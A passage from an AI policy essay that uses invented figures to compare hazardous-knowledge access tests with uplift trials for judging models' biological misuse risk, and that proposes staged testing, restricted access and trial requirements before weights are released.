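Under an uplift test, developers put safeguards where they would prevent the most harm. If 1,000 novices used Model A, 110 would succeed, but a perfect safeguard could prevent at most 10 of those successes because the other 100 novices would have succeeded with a search engine. If they used Model B, 250 would succeed, and a perfect safeguard could prevent 150 of those successes. Safeguarding Model B would therefore prevent 15 times as much harm as safeguarding Model A, with the same inconvenience to honest users.

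Kapoor and colleagues' argument for judging models by their marginal risk leads to the same conclusion, as does Peppin and colleagues' objection that finding information is usually only an early stage of an attack. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made the practical case when it told NIST that developers should start with the worst cases. A developer that goes through thousands of harmless microbiology papers has less time to examine what its model can teach.

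Restrictions based on uplift are also easier to justify to the people who lose access. A scientist who is refused answers can reasonably ask what the refusal achieves, and evidence that the model makes novices two and a half times as likely to succeed is a better answer than the topic's presence on the developer's list.

But the evidence is expensive and often late, and the developer can influence it. If Model B's developer tested only 20 people per group, the trial would miss the effect more than 80% of the time, and the developer could report finding no significant uplift. Millions of people might already be using the model by the time a proper trial was complete. The volunteers may also be poor substitutes for attackers, who could be more persistent or have help that the researchers didn't think of.

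Regulators could partly address this problem by reversing the burden of proof and requiring strong safeguards until the model passes a trial. But requiring a trial with hundreds of volunteers for every chatbot would be wasteful, so regulators would still need a cheap way to decide which models need one.

### Access as a warning sign

A developer could run a simple access test on every model and an uplift trial only on those that score high enough to cause concern. The Code already provides for testing in stages. A signatory runs lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or when more users gain access, and looks more closely if the results call for it. It must do a full assessment before release whatever those results are.

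This plan would fail for the two invented models if the first test were a simple test of hazardous knowledge. The test would flag Model A, and its developer would spend a lot of money showing that the model adds little. Model B would never reach the second stage. The first test therefore has to include the kind of help Model B gives, such as diagnosing a failed experiment from a beginner's vague description, and should let the model use any documents and tools it will have in real use.

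A broader test catches more dangerous models but also raises more false alarms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 of 100 models give novices substantial uplift. A test of hazardous knowledge might flag 12 of those 20 and 40 of the other 80, requiring 52 trials and missing 8 dangerous models. A test that included troubleshooting might flag 19 of the 20 and 55 of the other 80. It would catch seven more dangerous models and miss only one, but it would require 74 trials, 22 more than the first test. A regulator could estimate the real figures by running trials on a random sample of the models that had passed the first test.

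Such a test would be most useful for smaller models and specialised products. The leading models already beat expert virologists on troubleshooting questions, so the test would flag all of them and couldn't show which most needed a trial. While waiting for trial results on one of these leading models, a developer that hosts the model itself can restrict detailed laboratory help to vetted users, then relax the restriction if the trial goes well. A developer that plans to publish the weights has to finish the trial first, because it can't withdraw them after release.
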